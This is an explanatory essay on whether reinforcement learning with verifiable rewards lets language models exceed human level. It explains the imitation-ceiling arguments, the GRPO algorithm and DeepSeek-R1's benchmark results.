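# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an answer to the imitation ceiling, 2024–2026

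## The claim that imitating people caps a model at human level

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and its developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. AI companies began applying the method on a large scale in late 2024. Its advocates offered it as the answer to the "imitation ceiling", a long-standing claim that a system trained to imitate human writing cannot become much more capable than the people who wrote it.

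### Learning to predict the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first phase of training, pretraining, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text. At every position the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, as a forecast of which one comes next, and the text itself supplies the right answer. The penalty for a poor forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. After "The capital of Switzerland is", a model that puts 60% on "Bern" incurs a penalty of about 0.5, and a model that puts 5% there incurs about 3. Over a text of N tokens, training drives down the average

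L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. An automatic procedure, gradient descent, shifts the model's internal parameters a little at a time in whatever direction lowers L. The product of this phase is a base model. It writes by drawing a token from its own forecast, adding it to the text and forecasting again.

The case for a ceiling starts from the fact that L has a minimum, which a model reaches when its probabilities match the frequencies with which people continue each passage. Text sampled from such a model would be statistically indistinguishable from human text, with insights and mistakes at the same rates. L has no term for truth, so where every writer is wrong, a model that repeats the error gets a lower penalty than one that corrects it.

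Developers then put the base model through post-training, which until recently relied mostly on human judgement. Evaluators give the model's outputs a thumbs up or down, and the training makes the approved kind more common. Kahn (2026) points out in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that both phases therefore depend on what humans know. He gives the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought AlphaGo's move was a blunder, but it later proved a key to the win. Human evaluators would probably have marked it down in training.

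### The objection at full strength

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on making AI systems do what their users intend, briefly argues that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. It adds that where imitation has given superhuman results, the gain typically came from executing human actions faster and more consistently.

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, make a fuller version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs inherently lie outside that data. They add that human raters don't solve the problem, because raters can't reward a strategy whose merit they fail to see, and this creates an "impenetrable ceiling". As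 an illustration, they suggest that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from each stage to the next by testing their ideas against the world. Silver was still making the argument in 2026, but by then he had a stake in it, as the founder of a company with $1.1 billion in funding to build an alternative. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he says that a language model released into a society that believed the earth was flat would keep treating it as flat, even if the model kept improving its own code.

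This is the strongest form of the claim because it does not depend on a shortage of text. An imitator cannot discover that the people it copies are mistaken, and more text, a larger model or more raters from the same society would not change that. Silver and Sutton grant that imitation has reproduced many human abilities to a competent level across a wide range of subjects, but they argue that imitation "in isolation" will not exceed human level in many important areas. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, much of the industry had quietly come to agree by 2025.

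The ceiling mattered outside the laboratories because people cited it as a reason not to fear superintelligent AI. The journalist Timothy B. Lee did so in November 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He imagined a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not give her a superhuman grasp of physics, because they would contain little she did not already know. Lee expected language models to level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. He knew that DeepMind had trained its Chinchilla model on 1.4 trillion tokens and that the research group Epoch AI put the world's stock of high-quality text at roughly 9 trillion words. He thought better learning methods might well make up for a shortage of text, but that performance would still level off.

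Lee also gave other reasons, including the slowness of physical experiments and the way expertise is scattered across many firms, and he allowed that AI might eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. One reader of Understanding AI replied that millions of copies of a model, dividing up the work and running day and night, could be dangerous even if each copy stopped at human level. That seems right, because a limit on what each model can do does not put the same limit on an organisation of them.

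Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners are unlikely to cause human extinction because they would behave like people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a conspicuously bad imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. However, no human has ever had the means to take total control, so history offers no evidence of what a person who had them would do. Cohen and Hutter defend only imitation learners and say that other kinds of AI do worry them. Training a model towards a goal other than resembling people may lift the ceiling, but this safety argument would then no longer apply.

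### Two replies that keep to imitation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that training a model on human text does not cap it at human level. Training penalises bad predictions, and predicting a text can be harder than writing it. In one of his examples, a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer of the list only had to multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but a model reading from left to right sees 3,233 first and has to factor it to predict 53. Factoring becomes vastly harder as the numbers grow.

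Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a scientific example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind them. Suppose an AI trained only on texts from before 1601 had to predict each entry for Mars in Brahe's journal. Training would favour any internal machinery that captured how planets move, whether or not Brahe understood it.

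The disagreement between this argument and Silver's flat-earther example depends largely on how much of the written record consists of observations, and on whether anyone can extract what a model has learned from them. Human text contains measurements as well as opinions. A model that predicts opinions will reproduce the errors of its time, but one that predicts ships' logs and star tables has some reason to arrive at the truth. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) illustrates the difficulty of extracting that knowledge. If a model is asked where Venus will be on 16 June, a good forecast of human text is the answer a human would give. If it is continuing the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", a good forecast is where Venus will actually be. A model could therefore have learned the more accurate astronomy and still give the less accurate answer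 to an ordinary question.

The prediction reply also shows only that the training target has no ceiling at human level. It leaves open how close a real model, with finite size and finite data, gets to that target. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this. In early 2025 they judged that language models were not quite at the point of exceeding their teachers, and they cite research in which models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model of limited capacity lowers its average penalty more efficiently by learning common turns of phrase than by learning to factor numbers. There may also be a higher ceiling. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use predictive models safely, a model could go beyond any human in its training data by predicting what a more capable, hypothetical human would write, but it could not be made to exceed what any conceivable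 human could do.

Cunningham's own reply starts from the fact that a language model learns from a great many people, none of whom has seen everything. In his formal model a question is a row of plus and minus signs, and the answer is a set of hidden weights added or subtracted accordingly. Suppose the weights are 5, 2 and 1. Two people have each seen two questions with their true answers:

| Question | True answer | Who has seen it |
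|---|---|---|
| + + + | 8 | A and B |
| + − + | 4 | A |
| + + − | 6 | B |
| + − − | 2 | nobody |

Person A can compare 8 with 4 and deduce that the second weight is 2. That leaves 6 for the first and third weights. A has no evidence about how to divide it, so A guesses 3 each and answers the last question with 3 − 2 − 3 = −2. Person B works out by the same reasoning that the third weight is 1, splits the remaining 7 equally and answers −1. A computer that learns to predict both people's written answers recovers all three weights and gives the correct answer, 2. Averaging the two people's guesses would have given −1.5, so the gain comes from combining their evidence. Cunningham calls this interpolation and lists four other ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. It can average out the noise in human answers, sound like the relevant specialist on every subject, start from better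 assumptions than people do, or use skills that people have but can't explain.

In the same model, if one person writes down everything they have observed, the computer reproduces that person exactly and does no better. If people record only part of their experience, it does worse than they do. It also does worse when they write confidently outside their expertise, because it then learns a mix of knowledge and guesswork. Cunningham, writing in 2023, could not find a crisp question that a language model answered accurately and no human could. The main limit is that pooling uses only observations that somebody has already made. It can bring a language model up to what people collectively know, and to some combinations of that knowledge that nobody had put together. But it has no step that makes a new observation or tests a conjecture, so Silver and Sutton's complaint about correction still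 holds.

### What a checker supplies

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite AlphaGo, which trained on human games and went on to beat the best humans. But AlphaGo is poor evidence that imitation can surpass human level, because it also learned through self-play. Cunningham notes that a program trained through self-play observes directly whether it has won, which doesn't depend on any human's opinion. The obvious idea is to find a signal for language models that serves the same purpose as the final score.

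*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model as an answer to a narrower version of the objection than Silver and Sutton's. Developers had been improving models by having them copy step-by-step solutions written by people. DeepSeek argued that this left a model's performance "inherently capped" by the examples and kept it from finding better, less human routes to an answer. In its main experiment, the company therefore skipped the copying stage and rewarded correct final answers, however the model reached them, though it still started from a base model trained on human text.

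A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is right. For math problems, DeepSeek's model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that simple rules could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The reward is the number that training tries to increase. DeepSeek's reward gave equal weight to correctness, as decided by the verifier, and to laying out the response in the required format. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through such rewards, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is intermediate text in which the model tries approaches, checks steps and starts again.

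Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the power used to train it. A model uses more of it when it writes a longer chain of thought or attempts the same problem many times. DeepSeek's model scored 77.9% on an American school mathematics competition when it gave one answer to each question, and 86.7% when it took the consensus of 16 attempts, with no further training. Any comparison of two models has to account for test-time compute, since the one with the higher score may simply have had more attempts.

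### Three tests

People have announced very different achievements as proof that the ceiling is gone. Three tests separate them:

1. Does the model beat its own base model?
2. Does it match the best human specialists?
3. Does it produce results that no human had reached?

Passing the first test shows that the later training improved the model. It is weak evidence of passing the second, because a base model can start far below expert level, improve enormously and still fall short. DeepSeek compared its model's competition score with the average of the human entrants, and a model can beat that average while scoring far below the best entrants. The improvement may also come from doing reliably what the base model already did occasionally.

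Matching the best specialists does not show that a model can surpass them. The usual evidence is an exam or contest set by people who already knew the answers, so a model could solve every problem without adding to human knowledge. Passing is also consistent with the objection, which puts the ceiling at or near the level of the people imitated. Cunningham's analysis even suggests that an imitator can go a little further. He distinguishes beating the average person, beating the best single person overall, and beating whichever person is best on each question. He thinks imitation can easily achieve the first two, by reducing noise and combining expertise, and that only the third is in real doubt.

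Only passing the third test contradicts the ceiling outright, and even that does not show that training against a verifier was responsible. A new result might come from combining two facts that no single person had known together, which a pure imitator could do under Cunningham's account. Attributing the result to training against a verifier requires knowing what the base model would have achieved with the same test-time compute. Passing the third test also does not guarantee passing the second. A program that searches blindly through billions of cases can find something new and still fail at problems that any specialist would consider routine.

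## Why training against a checker is not bound by human examples

### Rewarding the result and leaving the method open

Pretraining penalizes a model wherever its prediction differs from what a person wrote, whereas a verifier checks only the result. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a model adding the prime numbers below 20. The model lists them, adds them one at a time and puts 77 in a box. A short program extracts the number, checks that it equals 77 and returns a reward of 1. The model could instead have paired 3 with 17 and 7 with 13 to make round numbers, or used a method that appears in no textbook, and received the same reward.

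The core argument that RLVR escapes the imitation ceiling is that a verifier gives equal credit to any method that works, so training can strengthen one that no person has used. Training on human solutions pulls a model towards the methods in those solutions, including the clumsy ones. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking a solver needs. A model trained on them sees few examples of somebody noticing a mistake and starting again.

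*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, puts both kinds of training into one formula. Each piece of text changes the model's parameters in proportion to

c × ∇ log π(o | q),

where π(o | q) is the probability that the model writes the text o in reply to the question q. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the parameters that raises this quantity fastest, and c is a coefficient. When a model copies human solutions, people have chosen the text and c is always 1. In reinforcement learning the model wrote the text itself, and c depends on the score. If c is negative, the update makes the text less likely. Human work still enters through the base model, the questions and usually the reference answers, but c does not measure whether a solution resembles a human one.

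Silver and Sutton object to human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences, but they accept human reactions as a reward when these are part of the consequences. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives what they call a grounded signal, whereas an expert who rates the recipe does not. Silver and Sutton also think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for reasoning, and expect that a system learning from experience could find a better one.

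DeepSeek's training provides a little evidence on that last point. When the company rewarded only correctness and format, the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, to make the reasoning easier to read, and this slightly lowered performance. The most readable chains of thought were therefore not the most effective. However, the base model had learned both languages from human text, so mixing them is far from a new medium of thought.

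### The precedent from games

AlphaGo learned from both human games and self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned entirely from games against itself. It chose moves by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The network learned to predict the moves that the search selected and the eventual winner. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

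According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 after three days of training. Scientific American quotes DeepMind leaders Demis Hassabis and David Silver as saying that the new program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". DeepMind had also redesigned the program around a single network, so the result doesn't show exactly how much the human games had held AlphaGo back. It does show that a system can greatly exceed human level at Go without human examples.

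DeepMind then applied the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presents the resulting program, AlphaZero. Chess programs were already superhuman, but people had put great effort into tuning them for chess and could not easily transfer them to another game. Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play, which passes the third test within board games.

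The analogy with RLVR holds for the reward. The rules of Go determine who won, just as a compiler and test cases determine whether a program passes. A surprising move such as AlphaGo's move 37 gets credit if it helps win the game, whatever experts think of it.

The analogy with AlphaGo Zero fails at the starting point. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because even a random game of Go ends with a winner and a loser, so it could learn something from every game. A random string of tokens will practically never contain the solution to a math problem, so a language model must first learn from human text until it sometimes succeeds. Lambert notes that reasoning training seems to have become viable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that earlier ones lacked the necessary ability.

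Self-play also gives the program an opponent that improves at the same rate, so the task never becomes too easy or too hard. A fixed list of math problems does not adjust to the program's skill.

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo Zero's search, and failed. It split answers into smaller parts and used a second model to estimate which partial answers looked promising. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess does, so DeepSeek capped the number at each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre answers. Training the second model to judge unfinished reasoning accurately also proved difficult. DeepSeek-R1 therefore has no counterpart to the search that made each round of AlphaGo Zero's games better than the last, and it depends on the model itself producing a good attempt.

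A game has an exact and complete definition of success. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing programs never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards. The precedent therefore supports only the claim that trial and error can surpass human level when the reward is exact and the learner can reach it.

### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model.

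In the experiment that skipped the copying stage, each training step used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each, or 512 in total, and each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens. The verifier then gave every attempt a reward r. For each attempt i, the algorithm computes an advantage, which is a measure of how much better it did than the other attempts at the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

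Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages add up to zero. DeepSeek's extra reward for following the required format makes no difference if all 16 attempts follow it, because subtracting the mean cancels it.

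Comparing each answer with its group corrects for the difficulty of the question. A correct answer to a question that the model always gets right should not change the model much. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes this correction with a second model, typically about as large as the first, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. This takes a lot of compute and works poorly for long chains of thought, in which later steps may reverse earlier ones. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a second model.

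*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a general formula for a correct attempt's advantage, the square root of the number of wrong attempts divided by the number of right ones. For groups of 16 it works out as follows:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Total for the correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
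| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

The rarer successes are within a group, the more weight each one gets. A single success in 16 attempts gets +3.87, while four successes get +1.73 each, or 6.93 in total. This helps the argument against the ceiling, because an unusual method that works only once still gets more than half the total weight of four successes. A lucky guess that succeeds once gets the same weight as an unusual method that does.

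The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to increase the objective

J(θ) = average over questions of (1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ],

where ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q). The symbols have these meanings:

- G is the number of attempts per question, here 16, and oᵢ is the i-th attempt at the question q.
- π_old is a frozen copy of the model, the one that wrote the attempts, and π_θ is the model as the update changes it.
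- ρᵢ is the ratio of an attempt's new probability to its old one. It starts at 1 and rises as the attempt becomes more likely.
- "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range, and "min" takes the smaller of the two products.
- KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, which is an earlier copy of it. The number β sets the size of this penalty.

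At the start of an update every ρᵢ is 1, and each attempt pushes the parameters by Aᵢ × ∇ log π_θ(oᵢ | q), which is the formula from *DeepSeekMath* with the advantage as the coefficient c. Clipping keeps 16 attempts from pushing the parameters too far. If ε is 0.2, a correct attempt adds nothing more to the objective once it has become 20% more likely. DeepSeek found the choice of ε crucial because a low value kept too many tokens from contributing to learning and a high one risked instability. For the first reinforcement stage of R1 it chose 10, a very loose limit that lets a ratio reach 11.

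The KL penalty is the only term in the training objective that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, and hence to the human text it started from. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slows the model's drift away from human writing but does not limit how far it can eventually go.

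DeepSeek ran this procedure for 10,400 steps. Each new batch came from a more recent version of the model, which matters because a stronger model makes different mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* compared two simpler methods that train on a model's own correct answers. One collected all the answers at the start, and the other kept collecting new ones from the improving model. They did about equally well at first, but the second did clearly better later.

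### When every attempt fails

Suppose all 16 attempts are wrong. Every reward then equals the mean, so the algorithm sets every advantage to zero. The model learns nothing from these attempts, even though the verifier graded them all correctly, because identical rewards don't distinguish the closest attempt from the rest.

How often this happens depends on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶, so the group contains at least one success with probability

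1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is called pass@16, and pass@k is the same thing for k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@16 is about 81% when p is 0.1 and about 1.6% when p is 0.001. In the second case, the model would need about 63 groups of 16 attempts on average to produce one success. DeepSeek's run went through its questions only 1.6 times, so a question that hard would almost certainly have taught the model nothing. Lambert describes runs by other developers that make hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set of questions. With 16 attempts per pass, 100 passes would give a one-in-a-thousand solution about an 80% chance of appearing at least once.

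An average success rate can hide this problem. *I-SDPO* (2026), which proposes a remedy, points out that the chance of a group containing a success has to be calculated separately for each question. If a model solves half its questions 20% of the time and the other half never, its average is 10%, but only about 49% of its groups will contain a success, not the 81% the average suggests.

Hard problems often fall into this region. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls it the "dead zone" and reports that a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of questions on which every attempt failed correlated strongly with worse performance across versions of a model (r = −0.86). The correlation does not show how much harm the missing signal did, because a weaker model would fail more questions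 and score lower anyway.

Learning also stops when every attempt at a question is right. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that questions with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8 reliably produce groups with both right and wrong attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, warns that fewer questions fall in this range as a model improves, because the model starts to get the easy ones right every time and still gets the hard ones wrong every time. The account recommends recording the share of groups that are all right or all wrong from the first step, because learning can stall while the other statistics still look normal.

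A verifier can reinforce a method that no human used, but only after the model has produced it. The model's first attempts come from what it learned by imitation, so part of the imitation ceiling remains. Lambert describes RLVR as turning behaviours that worked only occasionally in the base model into robust ones. If so, training would make the model more reliable without changing the range of solutions it can produce.

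However, p changes during training. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 80%, the chance becomes 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, and the share of groups with at least one success goes from under 2% to about 84%. The model now solves a problem that was practically out of reach often enough to train on it. The steps in a real problem are not independent or equally difficult, but the example shows how training can help a model solve harder problems without anyone supplying a solution. It is less clear what happens when a problem needs a step that the model would almost never write. Some developers use curricula in such cases, for instance by giving the model the beginning of a known solution, but this requires somebody to have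 solved the problem already.

### Four conditions

DeepSeek concludes that machines trained this way are poised to surpass people at any task a verifier can effectively evaluate, however complex the task is for humans. The argument holds only if the verifier is sound, the model can reach a first success, and there are enough problems and compute.

The first success depends on the base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters wrote longer answers but tended to repeat themselves, and neither improved meaningfully on competition mathematics. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size alone does not explain the difference, because DeepSeek later got clear gains from a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics. This fits the arithmetic above, which depends on the model's chance of success on the training questions.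 DeepSeek also judged that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning.

Even a simple verifier can reward bad reasoning. DeepSeek's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question will get 4 of 16 attempts right on average, as in the worked example above. Each lucky guess would then get an advantage of +1.73, whatever reasoning came before it. This is mostly noise, because over many groups one kind of bad reasoning should earn no more than another. But the verifier cannot distinguish a sound argument from a faulty one that reaches the right answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs, the form most new mathematics takes, out of the training set because their correctness was difficult to determine. Graders for tasks such as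 essay writing are even less reliable.

It also matters whether a verifier compares an answer with a known one or checks it directly. Lambert says that he and his colleagues first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but changed the name because a checking function can accept any of several correct answers, as unit tests do for code, without anyone knowing the exact solution in advance. If the verifier needs an answer key, the model may find a new method during training but not a new result, because every answer is already known. It could still apply what it learned to open questions afterwards. A verifier that checks answers directly also makes it possible to train on unsolved problems.

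After OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, participants in an online exchange discussed whether the supply of problems would limit this kind of training. One argued that OpenAI probably had a training process it could scale up with more checkable tasks, more compute and better algorithms, and saw no clear reason why it should not reach very superhuman performance in domains where answers are easy to check. Another replied that this would not work where developers could not generate verifiable problems, and that a stock of human-written problems would probably limit the improvement. The first accepted the caveat but still found the prospect of very superhuman skill in most checkable domains "pretty spooky".

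The reply is right that a fixed stock of problems limits training. Once a model always solves some of the problems and never solves the rest, all its attempts at any one problem get the same reward, and GRPO has no differences to learn from. But this limit depends on how many problems there are and how hard they are, and it need not fall at the level of the people who wrote them. In some domains, a problem is far easier to set than to solve. A program can multiply two large primes, ask the model to factor the product and check the answer by multiplication. It can do this endlessly, using larger primes as the model improves. DeepSeek generated some of its logic puzzles by program, including ciphers and arithmetic games. It is harder to generate problems that teach something useful and keep pace with the model. Silver and Sutton expect a growing learner to outgrow any fixed method of producing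 data, so they want the data to come from the learner's own interaction with the world.

Compute limits how rare a first success can be. At 512 attempts per step, DeepSeek's 10,400 steps come to about 5.3 million attempts. A model would need about a million attempts to find a one-in-a-million solution once, so a single question would use nearly a fifth of that run. Slow verifiers further reduce the number of practical attempts. Evaluating software engineering tasks took so long that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them, and it reported no large gain there over its earlier model.

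## What the same model gains from this training

A clean version of the first test would apply only RLVR to one base model and compare its scores before and after. DeepSeek came close with R1-Zero, the version of its reasoning model trained without the copying stage.

### One base model, before and after

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Its reinforcement learning took 10,400 steps and ran for about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. DeepSeek estimates that this cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) estimate that it used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining.

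DeepSeek tested its model mainly on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a number. The model scored 15.6% at the start of training and 77.9% at the end. The final score is an average over 64 attempts per question, so a few lucky answers cannot explain it.

The model's average response also grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 steps. The reward contained no term for length, but longer attempts were presumably right more often, so training made them more likely. For the first 8,200 steps, DeepSeek cut off every attempt at 32,768 tokens, and an attempt cut off before giving an answer received no reward for correctness. DeepSeek then raised the limit to 65,536, and both response length and accuracy jumped. The old limit had evidently been limiting the model's accuracy, so part of the late gain came from letting it use more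 test-time compute.

DeepSeek also looked for changes in how the model reasoned. Three people listed words that signal reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "retry", and the model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold during training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because longer responses contain more of almost every word. But steady growth in length would not explain the pattern for "wait", which hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not shown the model any examples of this habit during training, although its pretraining text will have contained people changing their minds.

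Most of the improvement came on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, the model quickly reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% at level 4 and from about 55% to 90% at level 5.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports scores on several broader tests for the base model and for DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot the company made from the same base by conventional post-training. The table shows the scores as percentages, and a dash marks a missing score for the base model.

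| Test | Base model | Conventional post-training (V3) | RLVR only (R1-Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese high-school olympiad) | – | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | – | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions, many subjects) | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | – | 42.0 | 43.2 |
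| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |

The gains are largest in mathematics and science, where DeepSeek had exact rewards. Instruction-following fell from 58.6% to 46.6%. The rise on SimpleQA is odd, because solving mathematics and programming problems should not teach a model obscure facts. Plausibly, the base model already held many of those facts and the training made it better at retrieving them.

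### What the later stages suggest about imitation

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, for public use. It went through four stages, three of which have working names:

- Dev1 learned by copying a few thousand worked solutions.
- Dev2 is Dev1 after a round of RLVR.
- Dev3 learned by copying about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning solutions sampled from the model after that round of RLVR, which DeepSeek had filtered for correctness.
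- R1 is Dev3 after a final round of reinforcement learning, which added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |

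Dev1 scores lower than R1-Zero on AIME (59.0% against 77.9%) but higher on instruction-following (71.7% against 46.6%). DeepSeek's account of the training suggests that the lower AIME score did not come from training R1-Zero on human solutions. Dev1 appears to have started from the base model, and R1-Zero wrote the solutions used to train Dev1. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, and annotators and another language model rewrote them in a conversational, first-person style.

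The 59.0% therefore seems to be the score of a base model trained only by imitation. A few thousand examples raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the way to R1-Zero's. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small number of examples, and Dev3's result supports this. Dev3 also learned by imitation, but from 800,000 examples, and its score of 78.1% matches R1-Zero's.

Imitation can therefore pass on this kind of reasoning very effectively once a model exists that can do it. DeepSeek found the same with smaller models. It ran RLVR for more than 10,000 steps on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which reached 47.0% on AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% when it was trained to imitate R1's solutions instead. That is still below R1's 79.8%, which fits the ceiling argument quite well. RLVR raised the standard of the work available to copy. V3, which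 learned from its pretraining text and DeepSeek's conventional examples, had reached only 39.2%.

DeepSeek's stronger hypothesis is that copying first limits what a model can later discover for itself. Dev2, which went through both copying and RLVR, scored lower than R1-Zero on AIME and much lower on the Chinese olympiad (73.9% against 88.1%), and R1 never closed the olympiad gap. But the models were trained differently. All of the reinforcement learning for R1 took about 41,000 GPU-hours, against 101,000 for R1-Zero. Dev2's attempts were limited to 32,768 tokens throughout, and it was also rewarded for keeping to one language, which slightly lowers performance. Any of these could explain the lower scores, so the experiment does not show that imitation held the model back.

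### Other explanations for the gain

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked examples, but its base model had been pretrained on many. DeepSeek says that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including substantial written reasoning, and that this let the model produce plausible attempts for the training to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these on purpose, but the base model may have gained some ability from them. The result therefore does not show what RLVR could do for a model pretrained without examples of human reasoning.

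DeepSeek tested a narrower worry, that the base model had simply copied an earlier reasoning model's long chains of thought. It took a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps of RLVR, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for a version with conventional post-training. The gain is far smaller than R1-Zero's, and the comparison is with the conventionally trained version, not the base model. Because the model predates o1, copying from o1 is an unlikely explanation for the gain, though its training data could still have included ordinary chatbots' answers.

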